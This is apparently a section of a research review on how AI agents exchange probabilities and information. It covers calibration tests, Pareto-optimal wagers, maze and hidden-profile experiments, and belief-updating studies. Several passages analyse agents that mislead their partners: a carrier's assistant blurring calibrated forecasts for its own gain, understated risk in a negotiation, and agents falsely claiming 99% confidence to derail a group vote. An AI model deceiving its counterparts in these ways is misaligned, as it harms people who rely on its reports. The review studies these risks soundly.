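Even without proof, the factory can compare reports with outcomes over many shipments. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies how much a self-interested forecaster can gain when the listener does this. The listener believes each new forecast as long as the forecaster's past reports pass a calibration test. If they fail, the listener stops following the forecasts and the forecaster incurs a penalty. The listener does not need a prior or any knowledge of what the forecaster wants.

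This test stops plain exaggeration. If the carrier's assistant reports 0.5 for shipments that are late 20% of the time, the record will show it. The test does permit blurring. Jain and Perchet prove that, when the events follow a stable statistical pattern, a forecaster that knows the true probabilities can pass in the long run with any reports it could produce by mixing its honest forecasts, and with no others. In their example, the honest forecasts are 5% and 95%, equally often. The forecaster moves one in nine cases from each group to the other and reports 15% and 85%. Both reports match the record. It could not pass by reporting 0% and 100%, because mixing only pulls forecasts toward the middle.

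Blurring can be costly for the listener. Suppose half of all shipments have a 0.02 chance of being late and half have a 0.30 chance, and only the carrier's assistant can tell which are which. If the assistant reports honestly, the factory hires the $6,000 truck only for the riskier half and expects an average cost of $3,500 per shipment. If the assistant reports 0.16 every time, it is still calibrated, but the factory pays $6,000 for a truck for every shipment because 0.16 is above 0.12. If the truck also spares the carrier its $2,000 lateness penalty, blurring saves the carrier an average of $20 per shipment and costs the factory an extra $2,500.

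Checking still helps the factory. Jain and Perchet prove that a listener who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as one who repeats any single action. One such action, never hiring a truck, would have cost the factory $8,000 per shipment. But the guarantee does not compare the factory's results with those it would have had from honest forecasts. A good record also does not prove that the forecaster knows anything about individual cases. Jain and Perchet cite a theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can stay calibrated.

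Conversation calibration exposes more of the blurring, because a constant reply of 0.16 fails if shipments are late more often after some of the factory's messages than after others. But sorting by the factory's messages cannot reveal the blurring of facts found only in the carrier's file. The stronger condition in *Collaborative Prediction*, no conversation swap regret, also rules out this blurring if the carrier's class of models can use those facts. Checking this condition requires comparing the reports with the carrier's confidential file, which an auditor trusted by both companies could do.

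A calibration test on a limited record must also allow for some error, because even honest forecasters have runs of bad luck. If the test allows an average error of 0.05 over 1,000 shipments, the carrier's assistant could report a zero chance of delay for 40 shipments that all arrive late, provided its other reports were exact. Jain and Perchet close this loophole by shrinking the allowance as the record grows. They also assume that a forecaster loses more by failing the test than it could gain by cheating, which may not be true of a company that is about to end the relationship. A good forecasting record is also weak evidence that a party will keep a promise about its own conduct, so experiments have to test promise-keeping separately.

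### Wagers between parties who disagree

Two parties can also cooperate without agreeing, and sometimes their disagreement makes a deal attractive. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. They want its policy to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Each player judges the policies by their own beliefs.

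In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They disagree only about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of looking red and a 10% chance of looking green, and Bob thinks the reverse. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

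A robot that maximized a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights, could not follow this policy. With equal weights, an even split scores 20 and a whole cake for either player scores 15, whatever the colour. With a weight above 2/3 for Alice, the robot would give her the whole cake even when it looked green. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must instead let the weights change with what the machine observes:

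player's new weight ∝ player's starting weight × probability that the player gave to the observations.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3. The machine also uses each player's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that player. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule becomes the weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi had proposed.

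The disagreement has to be large enough to justify the risk. Half a cake is worth two-thirds as much to Alice and Bob as a whole one, so each would prefer an all-or-nothing bet to an even split only if they thought their chance of winning was above two-thirds. If Alice put the chance of red at 0.5 and Bob put it at 0.2, the same figures as the two assistants' first estimates of a delay, no wager on the colour would leave both better off than an even split.

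Critch assumes the players have common knowledge of each other's posteriors and still disagree, so their priors must differ. If they disagree because of unshared evidence, learning that Bob wants the bet should change Alice's mind about it. The carrier and the factory would therefore do better to exchange estimates first and consider a bet only on whatever disagreement remains.

The wager is efficient by the beliefs each player holds beforehand, but those beliefs cannot both be right. The even split is worth 40 to the two players together, while the wager is worth 30 whatever the colour turns out to be. If they repeated the wager many times, at least one of them would average less than 20. Had they agreed that red and green were equally likely, each would have valued the wager at only 15, and they would have split the cake.

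Over a long series, the weights can become very unequal. If one player gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten observations and the other gives 0.4, weights that start equal end at about 58 to 1. The arrangement therefore has to be binding, because the losing player would have a strong reason to leave it. Critch also notes that a Pareto optimal policy can be unfair, since it may ignore one player altogether, and that players may gain by misreporting their beliefs or the value of their alternatives to a deal.

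### When agreement matters

The assistants need to agree on an estimate only when the estimate is itself part of the joint action, as when both companies must enter the same probability of delay on an insurance form. They could put the chance of a storm at 0.8 and 0.95 and still both favour switching ports. But they would need enough common belief that both companies will switch, which is a belief about each other's conduct as well as the weather.

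When the parties share a goal and one of them can act for both, agreement on the action is enough. When their goals differ, agreement on the facts can help them bargain. If the probability of a delay is 0.2, the backup truck saves the factory $4,000 on average, and if the probability is 0.5, it saves $19,000. Companies that plan to divide the saving need to know roughly how large it is. But the factory could then gain by understating the risk, so the negotiation makes the factory's reported estimate less reliable.

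A better estimate will not settle a dispute that is only over who should pay. Systems can also coordinate without exchanging estimates. Kang cites research in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without explicit communication.

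## Experiments with messages limited to an answer or a probability

The proofs about conversation calibration cover any party whose reports stay correct when the cases are sorted by the other party's last message. They don't show whether language models meet that condition with the probabilities they write themselves. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, by Mirah Shi, Marcel Hussing and four colleagues, tests this by comparing agents that tell each other their preferred action with agents that tell each other how likely each action is to be right.

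### The chained-parity task

The study begins with a task simple enough to solve by hand. Alice and Bob must choose between yes and no, and their evidence is three fair coin flips, each scored +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third flips, b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees the second, b₂. The probability that yes is the right choice is

1/2 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Each product is a parity, meaning it is +1 if it contains an even number of −1s and −1 otherwise. Each parity includes one more flip than the one before, so the parities form a chain. Alice and Bob hold alternate flips, so neither can work out the whole sum alone.

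Suppose b₁ is +1. Alice doesn't know b₂, so for her the last two terms average to zero and she reports 0.70. Bob learns b₁ from her report, then adds or subtracts 0.15. Alice learns b₂ from his report and adds the last term.

| b₂ | b₃ | Alice, round 1 | Bob, round 2 | Alice, round 3 | Better choice | Choice with action messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
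| +1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| −1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | no | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | yes | yes |

If Alice and Bob may only name an action, Alice says yes. Bob's probability is then 0.85 or 0.55, depending on his flip. Both are above one half, so he says yes either way. Alice learns nothing from his message, so she repeats her answer, and they choose wrongly in the third row. When b₁ is −1, every answer is reversed and they again choose wrongly in one case. Action messages therefore lead to the wrong choice in two of the eight equally likely combinations.

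These mistakes lower accuracy only slightly, because in the third row yes is still right 45% of the time. Over all eight combinations, the parties choose correctly 72.5% of the time with probabilities and 70% with actions. An action message is long enough to give Alice the information she lacks, since she would know all three flips if Bob used his one bit to state his own.

When the messages are probabilities, each round lowers the average squared error by the square of that round's weight, here by 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01. This holds only if different sequences of flips produce different numbers, which coarse rounding could prevent.

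The researchers checked the result with small transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models. They used 30 flips and trained a new network for each of five rounds, giving it one party's flips and the messages so far. The error followed the theoretical curve when the networks sent probabilities, but stopped falling when they sent actions. Each new network learned what its partner's messages meant from up to 1.8 million examples with known answers. Two assistants from different developers would usually have no such training.

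### Correcting distorted probabilities

Alice can decode Bob's flip only if he reports his probability exactly. Suppose Bob is underconfident and halves every distance from 1/2, reporting 0.675 instead of 0.85. Alice expects either 0.85 or 0.55. If she picks the nearer value, 0.55, she gets his flip wrong. The study also considers sycophancy, in which a speaker's number drifts toward the one it has just heard.

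A record of outcomes can repair both distortions. If Alice saw that yes was right 85% of the time when Bob reported 0.675, she could treat his report as 0.85. The researchers automate this with a small network that takes a raw report and the message before it, and learns from past cases how often each action was right. In the chained-parity task, they prove that this method recovers the exact probability if the distortion is reversible.

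The correction resembles the Converse wrapper of Collina and colleagues, but it uses a new raw report from the model in every round, so the model's own evidence can still affect later messages. The correction cannot recover evidence that never affected the raw reports.

### Maze experiments

The study next uses a maze task from earlier research on open conversation between models. Each maze is a 6-by-6 grid, about 30% walls, with one correct path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each agent's map shows a random half of the cells, and the two maps together show all of them. The agents exchange messages for four rounds before every move, then make the move the last speaker prefers. One wrong move ends the attempt.

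Small transformers trained on these mazes solved more of them with each round of probability messages, but not with each round of action messages. In one hard position, where the correct move was down, the first agent assigned a probability of 39% to down and 49% to right. The second agent, which saw the other half of the maze, assigned 89% to down, and after two more messages the probability of down was 99%. When the researchers deliberately distorted the probabilities, performance collapsed over the rounds. A correction that also used the previous message restored nearly all of the lost performance.

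The researchers then tested four pretrained models from OpenAI on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. The models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering.

| Message | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities stated by the model | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini | Slightly better than action messages for GPT-4.1-mini, similar or worse for the other three |
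| Stated probabilities after correction | The same four | At least twice the mean success of uncorrected probabilities after four rounds |
| Frequencies of each move in ten sampled answers | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-nano | Better than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, about the same for GPT-5.4-nano |
| The model's full response | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-nano | Success close to zero |

The theorems assume calibrated reports, but the models' stated probabilities were badly calibrated, so their poor result does not contradict the theorems. Correcting the probabilities improved both calibration and success.

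The failure of full responses is more surprising, because GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. Two copies could in principle have described their maps to each other, and they were told that they would need to share information about the maze. But they weren't asked for a full description of the map, and the prompt ended with an instruction to hurry because their moves were timed. The experiment shows that more text doesn't necessarily help, though a prompt that asked for the map cell by cell might have given a different result.

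### What the correction learned

The models may have learned more about mazes than about each other from the correction. Because every path runs from the top left to the bottom right, the correct move was right or down 97% of the time. A network trained on solved mazes could improve the messages just by learning to give less weight to up and left.

The researchers tested this with a crude rule that replaced a model's report with 50% for right and 50% for down whenever its top move was up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, so it seems to have learned something beyond this rule. The comparison with action messages is also uneven, because the correction was trained on 100 solved mazes and nothing similar was done for the action messages.

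A small improvement in individual moves can also double the success rate. The shortest path takes ten moves, and all of them must be correct. If each move had the same independent chance of being right, raising that chance from 80% to 86% would raise the share of mazes solved from 11% to 22%.

The way the researchers measured conversation calibration also weakens the evidence that it improved. They grouped a few hundred moves by the probabilities in the current and previous messages, with ten bands for each, so many groups probably contained only one or two moves. In a group with a single move, even an honest 50% counts as a large error, so the measure partly rewards confidence and accuracy as well as calibration.

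The correction needed little more than a thousand moves, taken from 100 mazes, while Collina and colleagues' worst-case guarantee requires a billion or more cases. But all the mazes came from one fixed distribution, and the researchers measured an average improvement rather than guaranteeing agreement.

### Exact probabilities that lose evidence

Well-calibrated probabilities can still leave out information the other party needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested this with two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. They also ran a smaller set of checks with Google's Gemma-4-E4B.

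In the monitoring task, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection result. Each agent reports its probability that the machine is in a given state. A formula then combines the odds, counting the inspection result once instead of three times. With either Qwen model, this gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of evidence. Because the formula combined the reports, the models only had to report accurate probabilities.

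The compatibility task works like the customs-code task. One agent knows what a customer ordered and the other knows what arrived. These details include the type of connector, which the agents' probabilities do not reveal. Combining the probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave the right answer in all 60. Both Qwen models reported their probabilities exactly, so better calibration could not have closed the gap.

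Chu and Shen also built nine versions of a task in which probability reports lose different amounts of information. For Qwen3.5-27B, the loss they calculated in advance matched the observed loss to within 0.03 bits, so the theory about complements predicted the size of the failure as well as its direction.

Asking a question first can make a short message more useful. In a lookup task, one agent knows an error code and the other has a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. With 64 tokens for messages, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the first agent sent the code and the second replied with the entry. They answered 74 correctly when the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code. The advantage disappeared when the second agent compressed the whole manual into a short string. The advantage also depends on the first agent sending the code. Gemma left it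 out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first then did no better than sending entries blindly.

### How models respond to another estimate

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revise a probability after hearing someone else's. A model that writes "70" may have been nearly as likely to write "80", so Dhayalkar asked for a two-digit percentage and calculated how likely the model was to write each number from 00 to 99. The model's credence, or degree of belief, is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities and divided by 99. If it has a 60% chance of writing 70 and a 40% chance of writing 80, its credence is 74/99, or about 0.75.

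Each measurement involved one real model and a scripted partner. The prompt contained a claim and an earlier answer that the model had supposedly given, such as 35%. Dhayalkar then gave the model another participant's estimate, such as 65%, and asked for an updated figure. The experiment combined seven earlier answers, seven partner estimates, four wordings and 45 claims. Including controls with no partner message, there were 9,135 measurements per model and 73,080 in all.

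Dhayalkar compared the results with a classic model in which people move to a weighted average of their own opinion and those around them. The weight on the partner's estimate is

(new credence − old credence) / (partner's estimate − old credence).

A model that goes from 0.35 to 0.50 after its partner reports 0.65 gives its partner a weight of 0.5. If it drops to 0.29 instead, the weight is −0.2, because the model moved away from its partner's number. Averaging allows only weights between 0 and 1.

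| Model | New credence outside the two estimates | Moves away from the partner | Average drift on true claims | Average drift on false claims | Simulated groups on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 22% | +0.23 | +0.25 | believe |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 19% | +0.10 | +0.10 | believe |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22% | 8% | 0.00 | −0.07 | reject |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 22% | +0.07 | −0.03 | believe in 83% of runs |
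| Gemma-3-4B | 34% | 13% | +0.10 | −0.02 | believe in 88% of runs |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.08 | reject |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 14% | +0.19 | −0.09 | reject |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 24% | +0.11 | −0.04 | reject |

"Drift" here means the change in the average of two credences when each responds to the other. The figures for moves away from the partner cover only cases where the two estimates were at least 0.30 apart.

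These results show that the models don't simply average, but ideal Bayesians don't either. Suppose Alice and Bob start from a shared probability of 1/2. Alice's evidence takes her to 0.9, and Bob's separate evidence takes him to 0.7. Their combined evidence gives odds of 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, or a probability of about 0.95. Alice should therefore move up from 0.9 on hearing 0.7, which a weighted average of the two probabilities could match only by giving Bob's a negative weight.

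Some of the models' movement was also unrelated to the partner. The researcher had written the model's first answer for it, and a model may return to its own view when asked again. Counting only results that went against the drift seen without a partner, the share outside the range between the two estimates falls to between 4% and 13% for every model except the smallest (38%). The figures for moves away from the partner do not include this adjustment.

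The drift on false claims is stronger evidence of a problem. The two smallest models became more confident in false claims about as quickly as in true ones, so they were not using the messages to distinguish true claims from false ones.

### From single exchanges to simulated populations

Dhayalkar also ran real groups, each with 12 copies of one model exchanging estimates for eight rounds. They discussed four claims, two of them false: that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and that humans use only 10% of their brains. On the false claims, groups of Qwen2.5-7B ended at an average credence of 0.73, groups of Gemma-3-4B at 0.79, and groups of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.14. How the copies were connected changed a model's final average by at most 0.11, while switching models changed it by up to 0.82.

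The results for 10,000 agents come from a simulation that ran no language models. Dhayalkar tabulated each model's measured responses, interpolated between them, and had the simulated agents look up their new credences in the tables for 30 rounds. Simulated groups based on four of the eight models came to believe the same two false claims in all or most runs. The tables predicted the next step of the real groups better than averaging did, which supports their use over short periods. The real groups ran for only eight rounds, so the simulation's results after 30 rounds could not be checked against them.

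Dhayalkar attributes the false beliefs to a small upward drift that accumulates over many exchanges. This explanation fits the two smallest models. But for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, the average drift on false claims was slightly downward, and their groups still came to rate the false claims as more likely. The averages cover 15 false claims and the groups discussed only two, so a model's average drift does not reliably predict what a group will conclude about a particular claim.

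Wording also mattered. In simulations with Qwen2.5-7B, the final average across all four claims was 0.76 when partners stated their estimates plainly and 0.48 when they sounded certain, although the numbers in the messages followed the same rules in both cases. Two systems that exchange only a probability would also need to agree on how to word it.

None of these agents had private evidence to share, so the experiment shows how models react to a bare opinion about a well-known fact or myth, not how they would react to a carrier's estimate based on a maintenance log.

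### Testing models against Bayes' rule

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) directly tested how models update on evidence. They used models that had only been pretrained, with up to about 15 billion parameters. They measured, for example, how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changed the model's odds that the next sentence would name Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare as the writer's favourite author. They compared that change with the one Bayes' rule requires, given the probability the model assigned to the sentence for someone who favours Austen and for someone who favours Shakespeare.

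The correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and generally rose with model size. But all the models updated too little. For the largest, a Qwen2.5 model, a typical piece of evidence should have multiplied the odds by four but only roughly doubled them. The test measures consistency, so a model with false beliefs about the world could still pass it.

A model can underuse facts in its prompt and still give too much weight to advice that disagrees with it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's change in confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian who knew how accurate the adviser was. The model's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the ideal Bayesian's after opposing advice, and 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. If two such systems talked, each might abandon evidence that the other lacks.

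The order of the evidence can also affect a model's verdict. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models the evidence from historical London trials in three parts, starting with either the strongest or the weakest evidence of guilt. A Bayesian who heard all three parts would reach the same verdict in either order. The beliefs of larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, roughly followed estimated Bayesian probabilities, but every model's verdicts depended on the order. Telling the models to update as Bayesians did not remove the effect.

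Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. But modern reasoning models could calculate exact posteriors and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence, and with code they could approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. One of the tasks was to identify invented proteins from a series of measurements. Dhayalkar's results are therefore weaker evidence about models that reason, because his method reads the answer before the model can write any reasoning.

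A correct posterior also doesn't guarantee a correct forecast. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, giving them evidence over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity and sometimes matched the Bayesian answer, but this did not reliably lead to better predictions of what would happen next.

In the protein task, the researchers fixed the prior and the rules connecting each measurement to each protein. An assistant has no such rules for interpreting a probability of 0.5 from another developer's system, so it could not work out what the number means through better Bayesian arithmetic alone.

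### Mixed groups and newer models

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* reports its maze results separately for each model and includes no mixed pairs. Chu and Shen used the same model for every agent in each test, and Dhayalkar's groups consisted of copies of one model. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when two systems have learned to use probabilities differently.

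Turkcan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, mixed different models, but only three sizes of Qwen3.5. Each agent solves a maths problem, and a component trained on correct and incorrect solutions scores the agent's confidence. The most confident agent sends a short hint, the less confident ones may revise their answers, and the group takes a vote weighted by confidence. Mixed groups of eight answered 80.8% of problems correctly, compared with 71.7% for a simple majority vote. In a separate test, eight copies of the largest model scored 80.9%, so mixing brought no clear gain over using the best model throughout.

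Turkcan also shows that false confidence scores can easily mislead a group. When four of eight agents submitted the same wrong answer and claimed 99% confidence, groups that trusted the claims got almost nothing right. When groups of the smallest model rescored every solution themselves, they still answered 50.7% correctly, down from 66.7% without the attack. Rescoring requires the full solution, so it would not work if the agents exchanged only answers and probabilities.

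The models in these experiments are also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. GPT-5, the only full-size model in the maze study, came out in August 2025, and the other three are smaller, cheaper versions. The models Dhayalkar used have at most 9 billion parameters, and most date from 2024. His method needs token probabilities, which developers of the largest models often don't fully provide.

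*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines what models believe and how much weight they give to evidence, and it includes GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Similar experiments with pairs of such models would show whether one model's stated probabilities are useful to the other without correction.

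## Experiments with open conversation between models

Unlike an agent that may send only a probability, an agent in an open conversation has to decide what to tell its partner and choose words that the partner will understand in the same way. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on both skills, using the maze task on which later researchers tried probability messages. Most experiments of this kind pair a model with a copy of itself, but this one also paired models from different developers.

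### Half a maze each

As in the later experiments, each agent sees half of a 6-by-6 maze. Both agents must agree on a move before it counts, they can make only one move at a time, and they have 50 turns to reach the goal. They are not told how to describe the maze. Because the conversations have no fixed format, GPT-4.1 reads each transcript and extracts the agreed route, which a program then checks against the maze under many possible coordinate systems.

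Each model first tried to solve mazes alone. With the full map, about half of the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse when the same information came as two half-maps. Nearly all of them did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

The size of the drop depended on the model. Two copies of GPT-5 solved 97% of the mazes, and their few recorded failures were grading errors. Pairs of Grok-4 solved 84%, pairs of Claude Opus 4.1 72%, pairs of GPT-4.1 23%, and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini only 1%, although that model could solve mazes on its own. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, agents that exchanged full responses almost never succeeded, but the only models tested that way were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5's score suggests that free text is enough for this task when the model uses it well.

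The table gives the share of mazes solved by pairs from different developers. The margins of error for these pairs are 7 to 10 percentage points.

| Pair | First-named model opens | Second-named model opens | Each with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 57% | 82% and 23% |
| Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 72% | 82% and 64% |
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 | 69% | 49% | 82% and 23% |
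| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 54% | 64% and 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 | 54% | 42% | 64% and 23% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 25% | 23% and 23% |

These results show no general penalty for separate training. If we average the two speaking orders, each of the six pairs solved more mazes than the midpoint between its two models' scores when each worked with a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged about 65%, against a midpoint of about 44%. Claude Sonnet 4's score with its copy is probably too low, because the copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grader counted as a failure.

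Davidson and colleagues also see signs that models work better with others from the same developer. On a score that gives partial credit for progress toward the goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did much better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with a copy of itself, but no better with GPT-4.1. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better partner than GPT-4.1 for any model, since it solved 64% of mazes when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 23% for GPT-4.1 paired with its own copy.

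Language models annotated 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings and found a disagreement in about half. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models of similar strength. If a mixed pair disagreed in half of its conversations, a comparable pair of copies would disagree in about 38%. Two different models from the same developer were not clearly less likely to disagree than models from two developers.

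### Settling what the words refer to

One exchange between two copies of Grok-3 went wrong because the agents ordered coordinates differently. The first agent used (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). When the first agent referred to (1,2), it meant row 1, column 2, which its map showed as open. The second agent took this to mean row 2, column 1, where its own map showed a wall. Comparing the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) could not reveal the mismatch, because those positions are the same in both systems. The first agent made things worse by also reporting (2,1) as open when its map hid that cell.

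Two agents in this position could read their maps perfectly and still disagree about whether "(1,2)" was open, because they would mean different cells by it. The two shipping assistants would have the same problem if they defined a late shipment differently. Exchanging more estimates does not help until the agents notice that they mean different things. The Grok-3 agents had this problem even though they had the same training.

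Agents that exchange probabilities for a fixed list of moves avoid this problem because the experimenters have defined what each number refers to. A long record of outcomes could also solve it, since the listener would learn from earlier mazes what "(1,2)" meant. In a single conversation, the agents have to agree on a convention themselves. In one transcript, GPT-5 set out a convention in one sentence by naming its format, explaining which number was the row, and placing row 1, column 1 at the top left.

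The opening message often determined whether this happened. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 opened by laying out its map in a clear scheme, fixing the starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing a first move. GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the map's symbols meant. Together, the two models solved 52% of mazes when o3 opened and 31% when GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its style. It still proposed coordinates, but it planned only the next few steps and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

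Two models do not always do better together when the stronger one starts the conversation. Paired with a copy of itself, GPT-5-mini solved 67% of mazes, far more than GPT-4.1 did. But when the two worked together, they solved 54% if GPT-4.1 started and 36% if GPT-5-mini did. Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote very short messages, and its pairing with Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better when Pro started than when Flash did.

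To isolate the effect of the first message, Davidson and colleagues had o3 write it and then replaced o3 with a copy of the weaker partner. At that point o3 had seen only half of the map, so it could not have passed on a solution. Its message still substantially improved the results of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models later helped less the longer they had already been talking.

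The annotated conversations fit this account. Progress through the maze had a correlation of 0.69 with a score for how thoroughly the agents had agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Planning more than three moves ahead was also associated with better results, but only among agents that had done this groundwork. These correlations rely on labels from language models, and a hidden factor could explain part of them. The experiment with o3's opening message is better evidence of cause and effect.

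### Facts that nobody knows are missing

In the maze task, question marks show each agent which cells it cannot see, and the instructions explain that its partner may have that information. Real files rarely mark missing information this way. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark in which agents don't know that their information differs.

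HiddenBench has 65 tasks based on the *hidden profile*, a design from social psychology. All members of a group get the same set of facts, which point to a wrong answer. Each member also gets at least one fact the others lack, and together these facts point to the right answer. The researchers wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one member's facts.

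In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts include a bridge to West City, a tunnel to East Town and a mudslide on the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so North Hill is the right answer.

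The private facts here are complements. A high river is a reason to avoid the bridge only if more water is coming, and the dam matters only if the river is already high. An agent that reported only its probability for each destination would therefore reveal little of what it knew. In cases like this, well-informed reasoners can reach a false consensus.

Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta in groups made up of copies of one model. The groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to closing the gap, with 67% after discussion and 98% with all the facts. Discussion did not help GPT-5-nano. On the three tasks the researchers wrote, human participants were right 13% of the time before discussion, 39% after it and 60% with all the facts.

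The next experiment tested whether the groups failed to share facts or failed to combine them, using 18 of the tasks.

| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarizes what the others have disclosed in each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of facts and objections, then a summary and a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent posts all its facts in its first message | 93% | 98% |

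Once all the facts were public, the agents nearly always combined them correctly, so the main failure was in sharing them. The two rounds of facts and objections belong to a short protocol that doesn't tell the agents their information differs. Each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

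The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting scores are surprisingly low. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark without any help, about three times their score on this sample. Random choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so some other feature of the set-up may have lowered the unaided groups' scores.

Asking the agents to share information was less effective than making them share it. On the three tasks that the researchers wrote, GPT-4.1 scored 23% with ordinary instructions, 37% when the agents were warned that they might have different information, and 47% when each agent was asked to share everything. Longer discussions did not clearly help. It scored 11% with five rounds, 23% with 15 and 13% with 20, but the differences among the longer discussions could be noise because there were only three tasks.

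Li and colleagues also conclude that larger groups do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of six improved more than groups of five. Each size above four also had only five tasks, none of which were used for any other size, so the results for the largest groups depend heavily on which tasks they happened to get.

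Telling one agent to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. If two companies used models from different developers, an instruction that helped one company's agent might hinder the other's.

### A controller that asks for evidence

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) added a controller that decides which agent speaks next and what to ask for. After each public message, every agent reports its probabilities for the possible answers. The controller reduces these reports and the transcript to six numbers, which measure the group's uncertainty, the disagreement among its members, how much the last message repeated earlier ones, how much new evidence it added, the length of the discussion, and whether the group has become confident early without good evidence.

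The controller then makes one of four requests. It can ask the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's to challenge the leading answer or to explain its own view. Or it can ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact, or for evidence that supports or rules out an option. The controller never answers the question itself, and the group decides by vote.

Babu and colleagues tested this on HiddenBench with 15 open models, again with copies of one model in each group. Groups chose correctly 8% of the time without discussion and 29% of the time when the agents simply took turns. Agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them reached 73%. Groups with the controller averaged 84% when it followed fixed rules, and 79% to 82% when a small trained network or a language model chose the requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the set, scored only 43% by taking turns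 but solved every task under the fixed rules.

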